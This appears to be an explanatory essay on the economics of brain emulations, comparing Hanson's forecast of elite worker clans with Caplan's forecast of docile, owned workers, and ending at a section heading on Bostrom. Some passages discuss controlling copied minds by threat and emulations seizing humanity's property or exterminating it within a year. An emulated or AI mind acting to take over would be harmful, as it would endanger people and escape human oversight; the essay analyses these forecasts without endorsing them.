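# Choosing which human minds to copy as emulated workers: productivity, docility and love of work

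## How copying turns hiring into a choice of which minds multiply

A brain emulation is a computer model of one particular human brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. Nobody has built one. To make one, a laboratory would scan a brain finely enough to record its cells and their connections, build a model that processes signals in the same way, and run the model on fast hardware with a robot body or a virtual one. If it worked, the emulation could hold a conversation and do a job. The economist Robin Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, calls it an "em" and expects ems to displace humans in most jobs once they are cheap to make. An emulation is also a file, so whoever holds it can copy it with its memories, skills and temperament intact. An employer could therefore fill many jobs with copies of a few people, and would have to choose which people to copy.

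*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a technical review of the field, distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation matches its target's outputs by any internal means, while an emulation matches them by running the same causal process, at some chosen level of biological detail. The report's example is a language model trained on a person's diary, which would reproduce the diarist's style and opinions well. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, it would most likely make something up, whereas a true emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The difference matters to an employer, who wants the copy of a good lawyer to handle a case the lawyer never saw. Whether the copy is conscious is a separate question, because the economic argument requires only enough functional similarity for emulations to replace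 people at work, as Shulman (2010) points out in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*.

Progress so far has come mostly in very small animals. According to a review by Zanichelli and colleagues, the data rate of neural recording has grown about a hundredfold since 2008, and the cost of reconstructing one neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the roundworm *C. elegans* to roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. Complete wiring maps, or connectomes, exist only for small organisms. The largest, according to MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026), covers the 166,700 neurons of a male fruit fly and took 44 person-years of work. The largest human piece mapped at comparable resolution is about one cubic millimetre of cortex, or 0.00007% of the brain. It contains about 16,000 identified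 cells, including 104 neurons that researchers had fully checked when the review appeared.

Researchers are still some way from turning a map of a brain into a working model, because images of brain tissue do not yet reveal the strengths of synapses or the electrical properties of cells. Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues (2026), in *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics*, attribute the problem to missing data. To learn how to infer these properties from images, researchers would need large sets of tissue that they had both imaged in molecular detail and probed electrically. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the startup Eon Systems says that it has joined a fly emulation to a simulated body and will emulate a mouse within two years. Its brain model is based on a 2024 paper by Philip Shiu and colleagues, which gave every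 neuron identical parameters. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026), reviewing a wave of popular fly demonstrations in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, says that nobody has uploaded a fly. Dates for a human emulation are guesses. A 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom put the chance at about 50% by 2064, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), and Asimov Press, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, also suggests the next few decades rather than the next few years.

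### From hiring to copying

The *original* is the person whose brain the laboratory scans. A *clan* is all the emulations that descend from one original, however far their lives diverge after copying. A *template* is a saved state from which an operator makes working copies. One original can yield several templates, for example from before and after a law degree, or from a tired evening and a good morning. Human output varies a great deal with fatigue, distraction and boredom, so Shulman suggests that an operator could save an emulation at regular intervals, find the state in which it worked best, and start every short task from a fresh copy of that state. He thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take under an hour.

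A *tweak* is a limited adjustment to an emulated brain that changes its performance or mood, much as a drug might, without redesigning the mind. The *subsistence wage* just covers the cost of the hardware, energy and support an emulation needs to run.

A firm that needs a thousand analysts can fill only one post with the best human applicant, because she has only so many hours in the week. The second post goes to the second-best applicant, and the thousandth to somebody much worse. Rival firms may bid up the best analyst's pay, but the others keep their jobs because no rival can get more of her hours either. A firm that can copy workers fills every post with a copy of the best analyst, so the second-best applicant has to compete with her for all thousand posts and gets none of them.

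As a rough calculation, suppose that a million people could do the job, that their ability follows a bell curve, and that the firm can measure it perfectly. The best thousand, or top 0.1%, average about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean, while the single best person is, on average, about 4.9 above it. Copying that person instead of hiring the best thousand would therefore raise the workforce's average ability by about 1.5 standard deviations, which is as large as the gap between an average person and someone in the top 7%. Real tests measure ability with error, so the actual gain would be smaller.

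### Two templates in one market

Competition does more than give the better worker an advantage. In an invented example that follows the reasoning of Shulman's account of a competitive emulation market, two templates, A and B, do the same job, and a copy of either costs 100 a month to run. A copy of A produces 105 units a month and a copy of B produces 103. Each unit initially sells for 1.

At first both templates are profitable, so their holders make more copies. The extra copies raise output, which lowers its price. When B only breaks even, A still earns a little, so A's holders keep copying until A only breaks even too. By then each copy of B runs at a loss.

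| Price per unit | Revenue from a copy of A | Revenue from a copy of B | Cost of either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.000 | 105.0 | 103.0 | 100 |
| 0.971 | 101.9 | 100.0 | 100 |
| 0.952 | 100.0 | 98.1 | 100 |

B is about 2% less productive than A. If they were human employees, B would be paid slightly less at most, but when both are templates for copying, employers would run only A. Rising costs can also make B unprofitable, as Shulman describes. If the price of output stays the same while demand for computers raises hardware rent from 100 to 105, each copy of A breaks even and each copy of B loses 2.

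A template with output *q* and running cost *c* survives only while the price *p* satisfies *pq* ≥ *c*. Free copying drives the price down to the lowest ratio *c*/*q* on offer, and only a template with that ratio remains. If B needed a little less supervision, so that a copy cost 98 instead of 100, it would break even at a price of 98/103, or 0.9515, against 0.9524 for A, and B would take the whole market. "Most productive" therefore has to mean most output per unit of total cost. That cost may include keeping a worker under control, which is why Caplan forecasts docile workers.

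The owner of A may well stop copying before the profit disappears. Shulman argues that an improved emulation that reproduced as fast as it could would capture little of the value it created, so its developers would want patents, or a clan loyal enough to limit its own numbers. Even so, the owner can keep B out of the market by holding the price just under 0.971, where each copy of A still clears nearly 2 but B cannot cover its cost. If the owner restricts supply further and the price rises above that, the holders of B start copying again and bring it back down.

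Two things soften the result. Jobs differ, so the best template for surgery need not be the best for accounting, and the market as a whole can support more than one winner. Hanson supposes that about a thousand clans would earn most wages. Pay may also stay somewhat above break-even. Hanson estimates that by the time laboratories have scanned a thousand people and found a thousand useful tweaks, almost all wages will have fallen to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and support. Where pay stays at even twice the running cost, a template that is 2% worse than the best can cover its expenses, and habit or a good reputation might keep it in work. The two-template case is best read as the limit towards which competition pushes.

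### What the argument assumes

Hanson starts by assuming that emulations are cheap to make. If a new copy cost as much as raising and educating a child, firms would go back to hiring the second-best applicant.

The argument also depends on competition. Hanson usually assumes competitive markets with low regulation, where a firm that runs a worse template out of loyalty or taste loses business to firms that run better ones. A single owner of all the hardware would have no competitors, so it could run whichever minds it liked.

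Law could also stop the process. Hanson concedes that strong global coordination could prevent mass copying, but thinks it would require surveillance that is hard to manage. Shulman argues that one country's rules would not last long. If emulation economies double every few weeks, a permissive country soon outgrows a strict one, and the strict one must either relax its rules or lose power. On this argument, only a worldwide authority could maintain the limits. The argument depends heavily on the growth rate, which is itself a forecast. With slower growth, a ban or licensing scheme would have time to spread before the countries that adopted it fell behind.

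The last condition is that minds remain too complex to redesign. Hanson holds that engineers would copy brains well before they understood them, and so could not usefully reorganise an emulation beyond a limited set of tweaks. If they could write diligence or obedience into any brain, they would hardly care whose brain they started from. Current neuroscience favours Hanson's view, since researchers cannot yet reliably read even the strength of a synapse from an image. But emulation would itself make tinkering easier. Shulman imagines operators who run experiments on thousands of copies, imitating the effects of drugs, surgery or genetic changes, discarding the many failures and building the next template from the rare success. In that case, the choice of original would matter most in the early years and less as engineers found more tweaks that worked.

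Hanson also assumes that when emulations arrive, other kinds of artificial intelligence will be less than halfway to human abilities, so employers will still want emulated labour. This assumption now looks less plausible than his others. If it is wrong, demand for emulated workers may be small, although any employer who did want them would face the same choice of whom to copy.

### The rival forecasts

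Hanson set out the idea in 1994 in "If Uploads Come First", an article in the magazine *Extropy*. Shulman cites it for the claim that owners would keep making copies until wages fell to the cost of computing. The philosopher Bostrom warned in "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004) that unrestrained competition among emulations could remove happiness, humour and even conscious experience from the future. In his 2010 paper, Shulman predicts selection for loyalty, with clans whose members accept deletion for the sake of shared aims. Bostrom treats willingness to serve as the trait that matters in *Superintelligence* (2014). In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects the winners to be smart, gritty and inclined to overwork, an elite on the level of Olympic gold medallists and heads of state.

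Two of Hanson's readers accept much of the mechanism but expect it to favor different kinds of workers than he does. Bryan Caplan, an economist at Hanson's university, expects employers to prefer workers so docile that they resemble the robots of older science fiction. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, expects selection to go beyond ability and obedience and favor minds that care about their work above everything else.

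## Hanson's forecast of a few elite clans

Hanson's forecast of elite workers in *The Age of Em* starts from wages. He argues that copying pushes pay down close to running costs, then asks whose copies could still earn a living at that level. In Gizmodo's *What Will Life Be Like When Digital Brains Outnumber Humans*, he puts the wage for a type of job at the cost of renting and running the hardware, plus the cost of training one emulation divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever extra it takes to get two productive emulations to compete for the work.

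The training cost per worker soon becomes negligible as a clan makes more copies. A course that costs a million adds 1,000 to the cost of each worker if the clan makes a thousand copies, and 1 if it makes a million. The remaining cost is mostly hardware, and a lawyer's brain needs about as much of that as a janitor's. In a passage Caplan quoted on the economics site Econlib, Hanson concludes that most of today's pay premiums for smart, healthy or attractive workers would vanish, because a clan can make the most skilled emulation as plentiful as any other. Exceptional ability would cost almost nothing extra, so employers would have little reason to choose less able workers, and those who now economise on lawyers would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors.

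### Why a thousand scans could be enough

Hanson estimates that wages fall to within a factor of four of hardware cost, assuming only a thousand scanned people and a thousand useful tweaks. These thousand people are the entrants needed to make the market competitive. They are distinct from the thousand clans that he expects to earn most wages once it is competitive.

So few entrants might be enough because one clan can fill any number of posts. Suppose that 990 of the thousand refuse to work for bare running costs. Copies of the other ten could still do all the work, whereas in an ordinary labour market most of it would stop. The 990 could still charge for whatever they do better than those ten. On Hanson's estimate of how productivity varies, the best of a thousand people picked at random would be about 50% more productive than the best of ten, and so could demand about 50% more pay, which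 is well within a factor of four. Tweaks widen the field further, since an operator can try every tweak on every scan. A thousand of each makes a million combinations, though most would no doubt be useless.

Hanson assumes that enough emulations are willing to copy themselves into new jobs and that they have not organised to avoid competing. With only twenty scans, the emulations could quite feasibly form a cartel and might keep wages high for a while. A cartel would be harder to maintain with a thousand scans, because nearly everyone competent at a given job would have to stay in it, and it would have to keep out each newly scanned person.

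### How far the best stand above the rest

If ability follows a bell curve, the best person in a larger pool is better, but the gain shrinks as the pool grows. The expected maximum of *n* random draws is roughly √(2 ln *n*) standard deviations above the mean, though this formula gives somewhat high values for the pool sizes below.

| People searched | Best person, in standard deviations above the mean | Output relative to the median person |
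|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.1 times |
| 1 million | 4.9 | 3.1 times |
| 1 billion | 6.1 | 4.2 times |
| 10 billion | 6.4 | 4.5 times |

The figures for ten billion follow Hanson's *Boost For Being Best*, a blog post with draft text for the paperback edition. He uses today's wages as a guide to productivity. Wages are roughly log-normal (their logarithms follow a bell curve), and from this he estimates that the best person at a task is four to five times as productive as the median. At that ratio, each standard deviation multiplies output by about 1.26, which gives the rest of the last column. Widening the search from a thousand people to a million raises the best person found by 1.6 standard deviations, while going from a million to a billion adds only 1.2.

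The best people are also close together in ability. In a pool of ten billion, Hanson puts the second-best person about 0.15 standard deviations behind the best, and the third another 0.075 behind that. The best person produces just over 3% more than the second and 5% more than the third. A clan can charge only for its lead over its nearest rival, so it earns very little from being 4.5 times as productive as the median.

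Hanson estimates that if output peaks at a 70-hour week, this lead would let members of the best clan take about 20 extra minutes off each day and still match the second-best clan. If the two best clans agreed on wages and competed only with the third, the best could take 30 minutes and the second-best 10. He thinks these figures are low, partly because many abilities have thicker tails than a bell curve, which would leave larger gaps at the top. Over the previous 11 years, each of the world's five richest people had been about 10% richer than the next, and a lead of that size would let a clan's members take an extra hour off each day.

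A reader of the post objected that even this small surplus would disappear, because a copy facing deletion would rather work for slightly less than the clan's agreed wage, and a single defector who allows further copying could undercut all the others. Hanson replied that clans must recover what they spend on training and marketing, so they bind members by contract to hand over part of their wages, and clans without such contracts go bankrupt. This explains why a clan would want the contract, but not how it would enforce it against a copy facing deletion, unless the clan controls the hardware or its members keep their word anyway.

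These figures all assume that whoever chooses can see true ability. In practice they would see a score, and the highest score in a large pool usually belongs to someone both very good and lucky on the day. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* recommends combining each estimate with prior estimates by Bayes' rule, which lowers the highest ones. If the score correlates at 0.5 with later performance, the top scorer among a million people is on average 2.4 standard deviations above the mean in performance, not 4.9. A perfect measure applied to only a thousand people would do better. An operator might therefore gain more by trying out copies of a few hundred good candidates than by testing another billion people.

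### Why so few clans

In the book's introduction, Hanson expects most emulations to be copies of "the thousand humans best suited for em jobs", but on The Jim Rutt Show, a podcast, he spoke of a few hundred people out of perhaps ten billion. By either estimate, at most about one person in ten million would found a major clan.

Differences in ability could produce a number of that size only if competition were fairly tight. On the assumptions behind the table, about ten people in ten billion would come within 10% of the best person's output at a given job, about a thousand within 25%, and two or three million within 50%. If the best clan earned twice its running costs, somebody half as productive could still break even, so millions of people could in principle be viable templates. The number of clans depends heavily on how far wages fall, and Hanson's "factor of four" is consistent with a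 wide range of numbers.

Hanson also expects concentration because people prefer to deal with those they know. *The Future of Inequality*, which also gives the figure of a few hundred clans, compares clans with consumer brands. He cites a study of food and sporting goods in which a few brands held most of the market in most product categories, though none had more than 75%. He likewise expects a few clans to dominate each occupation. A customer who has worked with hundreds of copies of one accountant knows what to expect from the next copy, but not from a stranger of equal ability. In his summaries of the book's chapters, the top clans go by a single name, such as "John", and discriminate against less common clans.

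Other forces work against concentration. According to a passage of the book that Caplan discusses in another Econlib post, a clan that supplies a mass market has to be large, but smaller clans can serve niches. In *Cooperate or Specialize*, Hanson also expects societies of emulations to be wary of clans whose members favour one another, because nepotism among copies could do more damage to a firm or city than family nepotism does now. He doubts that any single clan would exceed a third of the population.

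Hanson lists "a much larger number of viable clans" among the variations on his main scenario. The figures above make this variation quite plausible, since it requires only that pay stay well above cost and that familiarity matter less than he thinks. The workforce would still be highly selected, because even if everyone within 50% of the best could found a clan, the founders would be about one person in four thousand. Hanson's claim that the workers would be exceptional is therefore more likely to be right than his claim that they would come from so few people.

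### The traits he expects

Hanson assumes that competition selects for productivity, so he infers the character of these workers from the traits associated with productivity today. The chapter summaries describe emulations as smart, conscientious, agreeable, extraverted, gritty and mindful, low in neuroticism, and more likely than people now to be married, be religious and rise early. He says they love their jobs, and he expects them to be workaholics who work perhaps 12 hours of each subjective day (a day as the emulation experiences it). His leisure calculation assumes ten hours, and the book's introduction says only that most work hard for at least half their waking hours.

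The introduction has a much longer list of traits, and those due to age, poverty and law would largely remain even if employers copied quite different people. Hanson expects most emulations to work at subjective ages between 50 and a few centuries, and he associates age with more trust and composure and with less lying and crime. Other traits come from poverty, because poor societies today value order, hierarchy and hard work more than rich ones do. Emulations would be trustworthy partly because the law would hold a clan liable for its members, so the clan would police them. Religion is on the list both because it correlates with productivity and because poor people tend to be religious.

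Hanson calls these workers self-respecting and politically savvy, and "more defiant of rules and authority when young". He expects them to behave at work like people who get and keep power today, promoting themselves more and asking directly for what they want, but also flattering their bosses more and criticising them less. Caplan's robot-like workers would have no ambitions of their own to advance.

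Hanson does not claim much certainty for such details. Alexander's *Book Review* of *The Age of Em* on Slate Star Codex quotes Hanson as expecting his analysis to usefully inform at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and at least 10% overall.

### Experienced workers first, then the young

Hanson expects the first people scanned to be at the peak of their careers, and the scans to destroy their brains. Later scans would be of young people, who learn better. When emulations are new, buyers want ones that can start work at once, and a surgeon of 45 has skills that a gifted student lacks. But Hanson thinks that any mind loses flexibility with experience, so within a few subjective centuries an emulation can no longer compete and has to retire. The surgeon has already lost some of that flexibility, and many of her habits suit a human hospital. The student needs years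 of training, but a clan can spread the cost of training over many copies and gets a longer career from each.

Copying also lets an operator take more risks with training. Hanson expects emulations to want little variation in productivity among workers but a lot among trainees. An operator could put copies of one twenty-year-old through a hundred different courses, discard ninety-nine and fill every post with copies of the best one. Training the failures costs money, but the best trainee may earn it back a million times over.

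This strategy still requires somebody to recognise promise. Gullich, Barth and colleagues (2025) find that exceptional young performers have usually practised one discipline intensively and made fast early progress. World-class adults tend to have practised less in their own discipline and more in others, and to have progressed gradually at first. An operator who scanned only prodigies would therefore probably miss many of the people who become the best adult performers. Running emulations quickly would partly solve this problem. Hanson thinks that a typical emulation would run about a thousand times faster than a human, so it would gain twenty years of experience in about a week. The operator could watch a young scan's career instead of predicting it, but would still have to decide whom to scan, and few healthy twenty-year-olds are likely to volunteer while scanning destroys the brain.

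### Why the workers stay human

Hanson expects the psychology of almost all emulations to lie near the range of human variation, partly because each emulation starts with all the memories of the person scanned. In a talk, he remarked that somebody would have to convince a new emulation that it was the emulation, since the last thing it remembered was being the human.

Engineers could make only limited tweaks, and Hanson thinks it unlikely that they could remove a major human capacity completely. They might enlarge or shrink particular brain regions, or weaken an inclination such as the interest in art, sex or parenting. He expects the most entrenched features to last longest, including those that support social life and those that humans share with most mammals. Some features, such as ordinary language and manners, also serve as common standards, and a worker without them would be hard for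 others to work with, even if the change made that worker more efficient alone.

Hanson's timescale makes his forecast of recognisably human workers less secure. The period he describes may last only a calendar year or two, but emulated scientists running at a thousand times human speed would have one or two thousand subjective years to study their own brains. Hanson says that something stranger may follow. His forecast is most credible for the early part of the period.

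### From today's workers to a market of copies

Extreme selection helps Hanson's inference in one respect, because even a weak link between a trait and productivity becomes visible when employers choose people from the far end of the curve. If a trait correlates at *r* with productivity, people who are *z* standard deviations above the mean in productivity will on average be *r* × *z* above it in the trait. With a correlation of 0.2 and a *z* of 6.4, they average about 1.3, which is higher than roughly 90% of the population. Yet about one in ten of them would still fall below the population average on that trait, and with a correlation of 0.1 about one in four would. Across a thousand clans of similar size, Hanson's list could be right on average. But if one clan supplied a third of all workers, that third would share the traits of one person, who might well be irritable, an atheist and a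 late riser.

The calculation also assumes that the relationship stays linear even at the extremes. Researchers measure these correlations mostly among ordinary employees, and very few of their subjects can be near the top one in ten million. A trait that helps up to a point and then stops would look the same in their data as one that keeps helping.

Some correlates of productivity may not hold in a market of copies. Marriage may correlate with productivity because success attracts partners, or because supporting a family makes people work harder, but a copied worker has no partner or family unless somebody pays to run them too. Intelligence is a safer prediction, because the scan records it and its usefulness does not depend on the worker's home life.

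Copying would also reward traits that matter little today. Hanson expects most work to be done by "spurs", copies that are made at the start of a workday and end or retire by its close. He estimates that using them cuts costs by a factor of two or three. A brilliant engineer who could not accept being a spur would therefore lose to a less able one who could. Comfort with ending could outweigh the difference between the best person in a thousand and the best in ten billion. Studies of present-day employees cannot show how this comfort correlates with conscientiousness or grit, because nobody has ever had to work as a spur.

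Hanson's comparison of his workers to billionaires and heads of state raises a further difficulty, because such people owe their positions partly to winning contests for money and power. Ambition and hard bargaining help a person to capture value as well as to create it. If clans own themselves and sell their own labour, those traits should still benefit them, much as Hanson expects. But an employer who owned a worker's file would want the output without the bargaining. Hanson accepts that slavery is possible but argues that it would add little profit, since an owner saves little by not paying a worker who earns barely more than the hardware costs. This argument counts only the saving on wages, and a worker who never resists or negotiates might also be cheaper to manage.

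## Caplan's forecast of docile, robot-like workers

Bryan Caplan thinks the cost of managing workers would largely determine which minds employers copied. He expects employers to select for *docility*, a readiness to accept direction without resisting, bargaining or needing enforcement. He and Hanson began arguing about this on their blogs in June 2016, the month Hanson's book came out, and held a public debate that October.

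Caplan first objected to Hanson's method. Hanson reasons by analogy that if people usually do a certain thing in a certain situation, emulations will do it too, because they are copies of people. Yet he also says that employers will copy only a tiny, hand-picked sample of humanity. Caplan asked why employers would not pick "humble workaholics with minimal personal life" who serve them without complaint. If they did, he argued, most of the details Hanson predicts would be roughly the opposite of what happened. In a later summary in *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, Caplan called it silly even to discuss the love lives and religion of such workers.

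In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson replied that workers have varied widely in the past and remained recognisably human. Between about 1820 and 1850, men in the United States, France and Germany averaged 68 to 75 hours of work a week, and employees in rich countries now accept more open ranking and command than most foragers or farmers would have. He wrote that emulations might be "somewhat more submissive and workaholic" than that, but that analogies with people today would still be useful. He thought extreme submission unlikely because it would harm the work. He had argued in *Alexander on Age of Em* that breaks make workers more productive, that letting the mind wander helps them find hidden problems, and that people who attend only to their task often lose out to those who build relationships.

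They also disagreed about punishment. Caplan asked why owners would not threaten emulations with pain or death. Hanson answered that such threats seem to help only with routine physical labour, and that emulations are best compared to the few hundred most productive people alive, whom pain does not motivate. Caplan objected that research on motivation covers workers who are free to quit. He thinks terror works even for complex tasks when workers cannot leave, and he cites Stalin's nuclear scientists, who feared execution and built a bomb quickly. One weapons project is weak evidence, but the objection is fair, because research on workers who can quit cannot show how captive workers would respond to threats.

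### The five-page audit

Hanson then asked Caplan to rate the book against what standard academic theory would predict from the book's premises. Caplan (2016) answered that everything depends on which people get emulated, and that no standard theory covers that. He said that if employers copied the most robot-like people and treated them as slaves, at least 90% of Hanson's details would be wrong. Hanson wrote in *My Questions For Bryan* that he could not see how so much could depend on personality. He argued, for example, that easy copying would still push wages down, and that firms would still train a few emulations and copy them many times.

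Hanson challenged Caplan to check five random pages. In *Hanson's Predictions*, Caplan drew them from the chapters on economics, organisation and sociology, commented on them passage by passage, and concluded that Hanson was "only 80% wrong". In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson counted 23 passages. He set aside four, because Caplan had misread two, could not judge one and disputed only the meaning of a word in another. Of the remaining 19, Caplan rejected 12, or 63%. Six of those rejections came from Caplan's assumption that emulations would be robot-like, and Hanson said that without it he would have been only 31% wrong.

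The gap between 80% and 63% comes mostly from how the claims were scored. Hanson counts seven claims as agreements, including three that Caplan called "very vague, but ok". Without those three, Caplan rejected 12 of 16 claims, or 75%.

The six disputed claims all concern how emulations would live, such as whether they would form clans, disagree with their own copies, or make excuses. Caplan's workers would do none of these things, because they would belong to their owners' teams and identify with their owners' interests. But Caplan thought robot-like workers would make Hanson even more right about the competitiveness of the economy. The choice of minds therefore matters a great deal for Hanson's psychology and sociology, and much less for his economics.

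Hanson replied that the most productive people he knew were "not remotely 'robot-like'", and that none of the dozens of articles he had used on productivity ranked robot-like workers highest in modern jobs. He asked Caplan to name any workers who fit the description or cite any research. Caplan pointed him to the economics of slavery. Hanson reviewed that literature in *The Future of Slavery* and found no data on docility, but he did find that buyers in the American South paid more for a slave guaranteed not to run away, which suggests that they valued at least that kind of compliance. He also found that personality research links docility mainly to neuroticism, and also to agreeableness and low openness. He thinks that only the agreeableness would help in most jobs.

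His review warrants some caution. He put slaves at about 10% of the population of the American South, but the blogger Bradley Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, gives figures from 25% in Tennessee to 57% in South Carolina.

### From ownership to docility

Caplan (2016) expects a large majority of emulations to be effectively slaves, with little human personality. He wrote this in July to correct Hanson, who had described him as predicting that all emulations would be slaves with no human personality. Caplan reasons that most people would not see an emulation as human, so their legal systems would not either. He expects people to treat emulations worse than they treat other mammals, and more like characters in a video game. Humans would at first control which brains they copied and what circumstances the copies woke up in, and with no moral or legal barrier, they would follow their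 own interest.

Caplan thinks a selfish owner has reason to treat workers well only because the owner doesn't know what they can do. An owner who threatens to execute everyone below the 90th percentile of output has to kill nine slaves in ten. Historical slave owners therefore often added rewards, such as better treatment or cash. With emulations, an owner could make a few dozen copies of one worker, give them life-or-death incentives and record what they achieved. The owner could then set every later copy a quota it was known to be able to meet, and would seldom have to carry out the threat.

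Caplan sees little reason for this control to weaken. As the emulation economy grows, kinder treatment costs more, and workers selected for docility are unlikely to organise a rebellion. He doubts that emulations would be conscious, so he considers this a great outcome, in which humans are rich and safe and nobody suffers.

Testing a few dozen copies may be less informative than Caplan supposes. Copies of a wilful person might guess that a good result would raise the quota for all of them, and hold back. Peter McCluskey, commenting on Caplan's post, pointed out that the results would be a reliable guide only if tasks stayed fairly uniform. He also calculated that a human owner who checked on ordinary emulations once a day would see them once every three or four of their subjective years, about as often as shipowners saw sailors on the longest voyages a few centuries ago. Top managers would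 do millennia of work between checks. The owner would therefore have to leave a great deal to emulated managers, who could hardly be robot-like themselves. Caplan answers that a chief executive does not follow every detail of a firm either, yet remains in control. Hanson is less confident, and notes how little control shareholders have over public companies.

### What a docile worker saves

Caplan's main argument for docility is that owners of docile slaves do not have to spend resources torturing and scaring them into compliance. Owners in the past sent rebellious slaves to "breakers", who forced them to obey. Scanning someone already docile would get the same result more quickly.

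Econlib's *U.S. Slavery and Economic Thought* gives the accounting behind this. A slave's owner earned the value of the slave's output minus the cost of subsistence, maintenance and management. For an emulation, subsistence and maintenance mean hardware and support, which cost about the same for every mind. The owner's choice of mind therefore depends on output and the cost of management. In the invented figures below, hardware and support cost 95 a month and each unit of output sells for 1.

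| Template | Output | Cost of control | Profit per copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilful | 110 | 15 | 0 |
| Docile | 100 | 2 | 3 |
| Docile, with lower output | 97 | 2 | 0 |
| Docile, with much lower output | 90 | 2 | −7 |

The docile template produces 10 less than the wilful one but saves 13 on control, so its owner makes a profit while the wilful template's owner only breaks even. Further copying then drives the wilful template out. If the docile template's output falls below 97, which is more than 13 less than the wilful one's, owners run the wilful one instead.

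Caplan's argument about threats weakens his argument about docility. If accurate quotas cut the cost of controlling the wilful template from 15 to 5, each of its copies would earn 10, and the docile template would lose its advantage. Owners would give up much output for docility only if wilful workers remained expensive to control. Hanson makes a similar point in *My Caplan Turing Test*, arguing that docility could be such a high priority only if rebellions were frequent and costly.

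Someone both docile and brilliant is harder to find than someone brilliant. If docility is unrelated to ability, an owner who considers only the most docile tenth of Hanson's pool of ten billion people still has a billion candidates. Hanson's estimate of how far the best outproduce the rest implies that the best of these candidates produces 7 or 8% less than the best of the whole pool. In the example, that lowers output from 110 to about 102, and the docile template is still the better choice. An owner who insists on the most docile person in a thousand loses nearly a quarter of the output, which makes the wilful template clearly better. The two templates break even when the owner considers roughly the most docile 3%.

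Selecting for docility reduces output more when the pool is small. If laboratories have scanned only a thousand people, restricting the choice to the most docile tenth lowers output by about 16%, which is too large a loss to be worthwhile for the owner in the example. The control costs are invented, and a firm that one revolt could ruin would accept a much larger loss. With moderate control costs, though, the owner does better with fairly compliant workers than with the robot-like workers Caplan describes, even before counting any harm that docility does to the work itself.

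### The comparison with domestic animals

On 17 October 2016, Hanson and Caplan debated at The Soho Forum (2016), a debate series in New York. Hanson defended the resolution that robots would eventually dominate the world and eliminate human abilities to earn wages, and Caplan opposed it. According to amNewYork, Caplan said that people would scan only the most docile, efficient workers. He also compared emulations with domestic animals, which humans have bred for docility. Mark Bahner, commenting on Caplan's (2016) account of the debate, objected that breeders face physical limits that computer engineers do not.

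The comparison also hides a difference in the method of selection. Over many generations, breeders can produce animals tamer than any they started with. An employer who copies a person gets somebody who already exists, and can go beyond the most docile volunteer only by training or tweaks. Copying is much faster than breeding, since one choice can fill a whole workforce, but that choice also brings along everything else about the person. (Experiments on foxes and hens, discussed later, show what else can change when breeders select for one trait.)

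Caplan's second reason to hope for docile workers is that human-like ones would be dangerous. He calculates that if each generation of emulations had a 0.5% chance of seizing humanity's property, the chance over one human year would be about 40%, because so many generations would pass in that time. He reported that Hanson had admitted in the debate to a 30% chance that emulations would exterminate mankind within a year of their creation. Hanson commented that he had meant at most 30%.

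A risk of that size would give humanity a strong reason to insist on docile minds, but a single firm would have a much weaker reason, because it would keep the extra profit from a more capable, more wilful template while everyone shared the danger. Owners would probably give up that profit only if a law or an agreement among themselves required it.

### Free workers and reluctant volunteers

A reader of Hanson's blog objected to Caplan's idea that employers would prefer docile workers because they do not ask for high pay. The reader argued that modest pay demands bring no advantage if emulations own themselves and sell their labour. In a competitive market, every emulation accepts the going rate or does not exist. A proud engineer and a meek one both work for that rate, so the employer hires whichever produces more.

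This is a good reply on wages, but it does not cover supervision. A free worker who disputes every instruction still takes up a manager's time. The cost is probably smaller than under slavery, because a free worker has less reason to sabotage or escape, and the employer can replace a difficult one. If supervising the wilful worker in the example cost 4 instead of 15, an employer who paid wages equal to running costs would clear 11 a month on her, compared with 3 on the docile one.

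Hanson thinks free labour would also outcompete slavery. Slaves would either stage costly rebellions or be so docile that they lacked initiative, and firms that hired free workers would avoid both problems. Slave owners would also save little on wages. A reader of Hanson's post on slavery calculated that if emulations earned only 0.1% more than subsistence, monitoring that cost 0.1% would use up the whole surplus. But the same reader suggested that an owner could raise one emulation under brutal punishment, copy it, and merely pretend that the punishment would continue, which would spread the cost of the punishment over all the copies.

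The first people scanned would have some power over the terms. In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson argues that because early scans would destroy the brain, either the people scanned expect decent treatment or somebody kills them against their will. He expects the first scans to happen in a world that forbids slavery, so volunteers could refuse any offer that left their copies at an owner's mercy.

But they could refuse only before the scan. Afterwards, their protection would depend on whether courts enforced the promises made to them, and Caplan assumes that courts would not. Hanson concedes that attitudes to slavery might change, and that if the law allowed slavery, copies of a single productive slave could fill every slave job. Another commenter on Caplan's post, Matt Cederholm, asked why employers would not scan people who enjoy servitude. Such volunteers might accept terms that a successful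 surgeon would reject.

Hanson and Caplan agree that competition would favour the most productive arrangement, so the answer to their dispute depends on who controls the template and how much docility lowers output. If emulations control their own templates, they keep what they win by bargaining, and an employer gains little from meekness. If outsiders own the templates, they lose from every act of resistance, and they will choose docile minds unless the lost output outweighs the benefit of easier control. Neither man measured the lost output. Caplan offered the example of the Soviet scientists but no studies, and Hanson's research on productivity came from workers who were free to leave.

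## Bostrom, Shulman and Alexander on selection for willingness and loyalty

Caplan's docile worker saves an owner money by not resisting. A worker who wanted what the owner wanted would save more, because the owner could leave her unsupervised. Nick Bostrom, Carl Shulman and Scott Alexander think competition would select emulations for what they want as well as for how well they do their jobs. They differ on whom the workers would serve and on how much of a human mind would survive this selection.

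### Bostrom's willing servants

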